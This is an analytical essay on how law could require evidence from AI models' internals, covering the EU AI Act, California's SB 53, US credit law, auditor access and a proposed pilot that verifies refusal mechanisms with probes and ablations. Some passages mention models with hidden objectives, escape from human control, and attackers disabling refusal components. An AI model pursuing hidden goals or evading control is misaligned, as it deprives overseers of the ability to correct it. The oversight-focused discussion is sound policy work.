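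Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies only to uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, whereas medical devices are generally high-risk under Annex I. A rejected borrower could therefore demand an explanation, but a patient whose scan the detector misread usually could not. (Annex III does include emergency triage, which might cover some hospital software.)

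Evidence from circuits would be an unreliable basis for such explanations at present. Mahale also turned the GPT-2 circuits into statements addressed to an affected person. Even when only two statements were possible, 39.5% of pairs of analyses produced different ones, compared with the 50% expected if each statement were chosen at random.

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them (including adversarially), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers may use interpretability for some of this, but the article doesn't require it.

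Most of these requirements don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I products to 2 August 2028. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't start until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

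The same regulation lets small and medium-sized companies file the Annex IV documentation on a simplified form, which inspection bodies must accept. The maker of a single-purpose detector may well be a small company, so the providers best able to explain how their systems work may file shorter explanations than other providers do.

### California's SB 53 and US credit law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summarise their assessments of those risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They can meet these duties with documentation and test results, without examining their models' internals.

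Seth and Sankarapu count SB 53 among the laws with the widest gap between what developers must assess and what outsiders can check. A report that a model poses little risk of escaping human control is partly a claim about what the model would do in situations nobody has tested. Seth and Sankarapu also write that the law has no civil penalties. This appears to be a mistake, since the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

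US credit law comes closer to requiring a declared mechanism. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements it, rules out replies such as "you did not reach the required score". Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason.

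A lender using a points-based scorecard can see which items lowered the applicant's score, but one using a neural network has to estimate which inputs mattered, and different methods can give different answers. The notice is therefore a small claim about how the system works, and it can be false. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives mortgage assessments as a case where the law keeps opaque models out. That slightly overstates the law, which requires accurate reasons but doesn't ban any type of model.

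The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, stated in 2022 guidance that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a failure to give specific reasons. The agency can easily withdraw guidance, and it withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give reasons doesn't depend on guidance, because it is in the statute and the regulation.

| Text | What it requires | Kind of demand | Starting date |
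|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex IV | The system's general logic and design choices | Documentation | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Outputs that users and overseers can interpret | Information for users | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Tests and reduction of systemic risks | Documentation and behavioural evidence | August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a decision | Reasons | August 2026, at least on paper |
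| SB 53 | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Documentation | January 2026 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for a refusal | Reasons | Already in force |

### Who could look inside

An inspector who wants to check a declared mechanism needs access to the model's weights. Annex VII of the EU's AI Act already allows a notified body (an organisation authorised to check products before sale) to examine a trained model and its parameters if all other reasonable ways of checking it have proved insufficient.

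The 2026 regulation gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. For certain systems, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, the office can now order access to the system and explanations of it. It can also appoint outside auditors and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. The office could use these powers to investigate how a system works, but the provider would not have to declare a mechanism in advance.

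In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can't tell whether officials study a model's internals or only its answers.

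AI companies have also begun to give outsiders access voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

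These arrangements show that companies can give outsiders close access without making their models public. But the publication limits could matter more for evidence about mechanism than for test results. A company could reasonably keep confidential which components make its model refuse dangerous requests, since an attacker might use that information to disable them. Readers of a redacted report would then have to take the auditor's word for the finding. A long delay could also be a problem if the company replaced the model before the report came out.

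### Five ways to write the rule

A rule about evidence from a model's internals could be much weaker than a requirement to prove a declared mechanism. Weaker rules are easier to justify because they depend on fewer of the seven premises.

| Design | What the provider has to do | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report what internal evidence it has | Only that the evidence is sometimes informative (a weak form of 7) |
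| Backing for voluntary claims | Prove any mechanism it chooses to advertise | 3, 4 and 6, for the advertised claim |
| Voluntary pilot | Let outsiders repeat its internal tests | None in advance, since the pilot is a way to test 3 to 6 |
| Required evidence in narrow systems | Prove named claims about how the system works | All seven, for those systems |
| Condition of release | Prove how a frontier model works before releasing it | All seven, for frontier models |

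A disclosure rule could require the provider to state what evidence it has from the system's weights and activations, including unfavourable evidence, or to state that it has none. Every provider could comply today. Amodei's essay proposes a similar rule requiring frontier companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Amodei hopes this would let companies learn from one another and show the public which of them behave more responsibly.

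Under such a rule, a provider can avoid reporting unfavorable findings by not looking for them. A legislature could reduce this problem by making large providers list the methods they tried, and explain why if they tried none. It would still have to accept a short answer from a provider that had made no serious attempt.

Under the next design, a provider could stay silent about how its system works, but would need evidence for anything it claimed. If it advertised that its software "looks only at the lungs", it would need the evidence before the advertisement appeared. US advertising law already requires a reasonable basis for factual claims, and SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The rule wouldn't depend on premise 5, because the provider could choose a claim narrow enough to prove.

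The rule would also catch some real overstatements. The makers of Steerling-8B, a general-purpose language model, built it around thousands of named concepts, but when Basu and colleagues tested it on patients' messages, changing the concepts linked to hazards had no more effect than changing random ones. A hospital that bought the model because of those concepts would have good reason to complain. Developers could avoid the rule by claiming nothing, so it would work best where buyers insist on knowing how a product works.

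### Seth and Sankarapu's pilot

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators who already have voluntary access to frontier models to add evidence from the internals to their tests. Their pilot has six parts:

| Part | What it involves | Feasible today? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that the model reliably does something in a given context, which the verifier can check on its own test prompts | Yes |
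| Evidence | A probe, an ablation, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training | Partly |
| Floors | A probe score of at least 0.95, an ablation effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations, and some increase after training | Yes, if someone defines them more precisely |
| Enclave | The verifier repeats the analysis in sealed hardware that keeps the weights secret | For models of about 7 to 70 billion weights |
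| Computing budget | A limit fixed beforehand, such as one day on an H100 chip | Yes |
| Publication | A report whether the evidence holds up or not | Yes, if the provider agrees |

Suppose a provider claims that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. It supplies the usual refusal rates and the three kinds of internal evidence. A probe must predict from the model's activations whether a prompt asks for such help. An ablation must identify components whose removal makes the model refuse much less often. A comparison of the model before and after safety training must show that the direction the probe reads, or the circuit, emerged during that training.

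The verifier reruns the provider's published code inside the enclave and records any deviation from it. A fixed budget limits the provider's costs and stops the verifier from searching until it finds a failure. At the rental price assumed earlier, one day on an H100 would cost about $72. The limit doesn't apply to the provider's own preparations, so the provider could still rehearse privately.

The floors need more work. The probe floor is clear, but a probe could reach 0.95 just by recognising words about pathogens, as the probe on Qwen may have done with medical hazards. The ablation is meant to catch this, and its floor of 1.5 standard deviations "of the refusal-rate distribution" is ambiguous. One reading is the chance variation between batches of prompts. If the model refuses 98% of the time and each batch has 100 prompts, the standard deviation is

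√(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 100) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

An effect of 1.5 standard deviations would then be a drop of only 2.1 percentage points, so the model would still refuse about 96% of the prompts after losing the components that supposedly make it refuse. With batches of 1,000 prompts, a drop of 0.7 points would be enough. Seth and Sankarapu also want the ablation to push refusals below a threshold, but they don't say what that threshold should be. A minimum effect stated as a share of refusals, such as "removing these components must at least halve the refusal rate", would be harder to misread.

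The comparison with the model before safety training has a similar problem, because even a tiny increase counts. It also requires access to the earlier model, which companies may consider too valuable to share. Seth and Sankarapu consider this comparison, and full ablation studies of models with more than 405 billion weights, not yet feasible. But a verifier could already make the comparison for some open models, whose developers publish both the finished version and the one from before safety training.

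More seriously, the pilot doesn't test the claims that motivate it. Seth and Sankarapu's main argument concerns claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden objective. But the pilot accepts only claims that the verifier can check on a set of test prompts, and no set of prompts could settle whether a model has a hidden objective. The pilot would accept a claim that the model refuses certain requests, but ordinary tests already give good evidence about that.

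The pilot also requires much less than a declared mechanism. A successful result would show that the model represents the danger in a request, that certain components help it refuse, and that training probably produced both. The provider would not have to state the steps between the request and the refusal, or show that no rewording of the request could bypass those steps. Such a result would be similar to showing that the fluid detector misses more cases when one part is removed, without knowing whether that part measures an angle.

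The pilot would still be worth running because it would show whether independent verifiers can reproduce such evidence. Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a submission under Article 55 could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit of this kind. If verifiers can't reproduce the evidence, they want governments to narrow the claims developers have to support rather than base a standard on weak evidence.

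### Required evidence for a narrow system

A rule for software like the fluid detector could go further because the provider can build the network around its declared mechanism. Its main provisions might be these:

1. The rule applies to software with a single medical purpose whose failure could cause death or serious injury.
2. The provider either proves its declared mechanism or shows in a clinical trial that the software benefits patients.
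3. A provider that chooses the mechanism declares which measurements the software takes from a scan, where in the network each one is, and that the output depends on nothing else.
4. An auditor chosen by the regulator tests the declaration on the weights that hospitals will use, with scans and settings that the provider hasn't seen.
5. The auditor compares the measurements with those of radiologists and reports the errors separately for each hospital and type of scanner.
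6. If the evidence falls short, the regulator records the mechanism as "not shown", and the provider can still run a trial.
7. The provider repeats the tests after every retraining.
8. The rule expires after five years unless the legislature renews it.

The choice in the second provision matters because good outcomes can justify approval even when nobody knows the mechanism, as with lithium. It also protects a provider whose network works well but can't be explained. Avionics manufacturers can similarly choose whether to follow DO-178C. A provider that planned frequent retraining would probably prefer to prove the mechanism, because repeating the tests would cost far less than repeating the trial.

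*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* lists, among its requirements, that someone verify whether a corrected fault stays corrected and whether the correction has side effects. If the provider retrained the detector to ignore a scanner's mark, for example, the auditor should check that a later update hadn't made the detector rely on the mark again, and that the retraining hadn't made it worse at measuring angles.

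The rule has an expiry date because the methods are changing quickly and early rules tend to stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they want standards for auditing interpretability to be only one part of judging a study. When the rule expired, someone would have to check whether detectors that passed had done better in hospitals than detectors approved after a trial.

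The European Union could introduce part of this without passing a new law. The European Commission can amend Annex IV as technology advances, and amendments take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The Commission could specify that the "general logic" of certain systems must include the intermediate steps between input and output, along with evidence for those steps. But this power covers only information needed to assess compliance with the Act's existing requirements. An amendment could therefore improve the documentation, but probably couldn't make a proven mechanism a separate requirement.

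This design needs all seven premises to hold, but only for systems of this kind. Two are untested even for these systems. No regulator has used a declared mechanism in place of a design (premise 2), and no two independent teams have audited the same declaration (premise 4). A pilot with a few fluid detectors could test both at modest cost, and it would be closer to the rule regulators might write than a pilot on refusals in language models would be.

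### Proof as a condition of release

The strictest design would prohibit a company from releasing a frontier model until it had proved how the model works. This would address a concern raised by Amodei, who expects such models to become central to the economy and national security and calls it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". It would also give companies a strong reason to pay for research into how their models work.

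No company could comply with such a requirement today, because nobody can explain most of what a frontier model computes. The regulator would have to block every new model or accept evidence that didn't prove the provider's claim. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim accepted on such evidence "fragile", meaning that outsiders can't reproduce the check or that the evidence doesn't support what the provider asserts. A fragile claim may be true, but people tend to trust it more than they should. It would be more honest to argue directly for halting frontier development than to seek a halt through a condition that nobody can meet.

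A regulator could instead forbid release while warning signs remain unresolved, for example when a probe and an intervention both point to a hidden objective. This avoids premise 5 because no one has to explain the whole model. It does require someone outside the company to examine the model, which could be possible through arrangements like METR's access at Anthropic.

### Whether a mandate is premature

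In the 2025 essay, Amodei argued that it made no sense to require companies to examine their models' internals, "at least at this stage", because the practice was too undeveloped and "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". Amodei preferred light rules on disclosure, more research, and export controls on chips to give that research time to mature. Lawfare also quotes Amodei warning that it is easy to "set rules about the wrong things" when a technology is advancing rapidly.

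Amodei runs a company that such a law would bind, which is a reason for some caution. But self-interest doesn't clearly favour this position. Anthropic is a leader in interpretability, and the essay says the company will try to turn this into a commercial advantage, so a mandate might have hurt its competitors more.

The European Union's experience supports the argument for waiting. Its legislators set dates for the high-risk requirements before the technical standards existed, and then had to postpone those dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that companies faced a heavier burden than expected because the standards were late and the bodies that check compliance were slow to be set up. A rule on declared mechanisms would need more new standards than the AI Act did, including some on questions that researchers still dispute, such as which alignment maps to allow.

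Waiting also has drawbacks, because companies have less reason to build models that others can inspect if no buyer or regulator asks for them, and a design chosen for other reasons may be hard to explain later. The argument that nobody knows what to ask for is weaker for small systems. A regulator can ask the maker of a fluid detector to show that the output depends only on two measured angles, and an inspector can check the wiring. Amodei was writing about frontier models and didn't consider small systems.

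By June 2026 Amodei wanted regulation that went well beyond disclosure. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports on an essay arguing that governments should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. A government could use that power on the basis of test results alone, without requiring companies to prove how their models work.

The 2025 essay also gives two dates for judging whether circumstances have changed. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and Amodei bet on a sophisticated and reliable way of diagnosing even very advanced models within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). Meeting either target would strengthen the case for requiring companies to look for problems. It wouldn't be enough to justify requiring a declared mechanism, because a method can find most faults in a model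 and still leave most of its computation unexplained.
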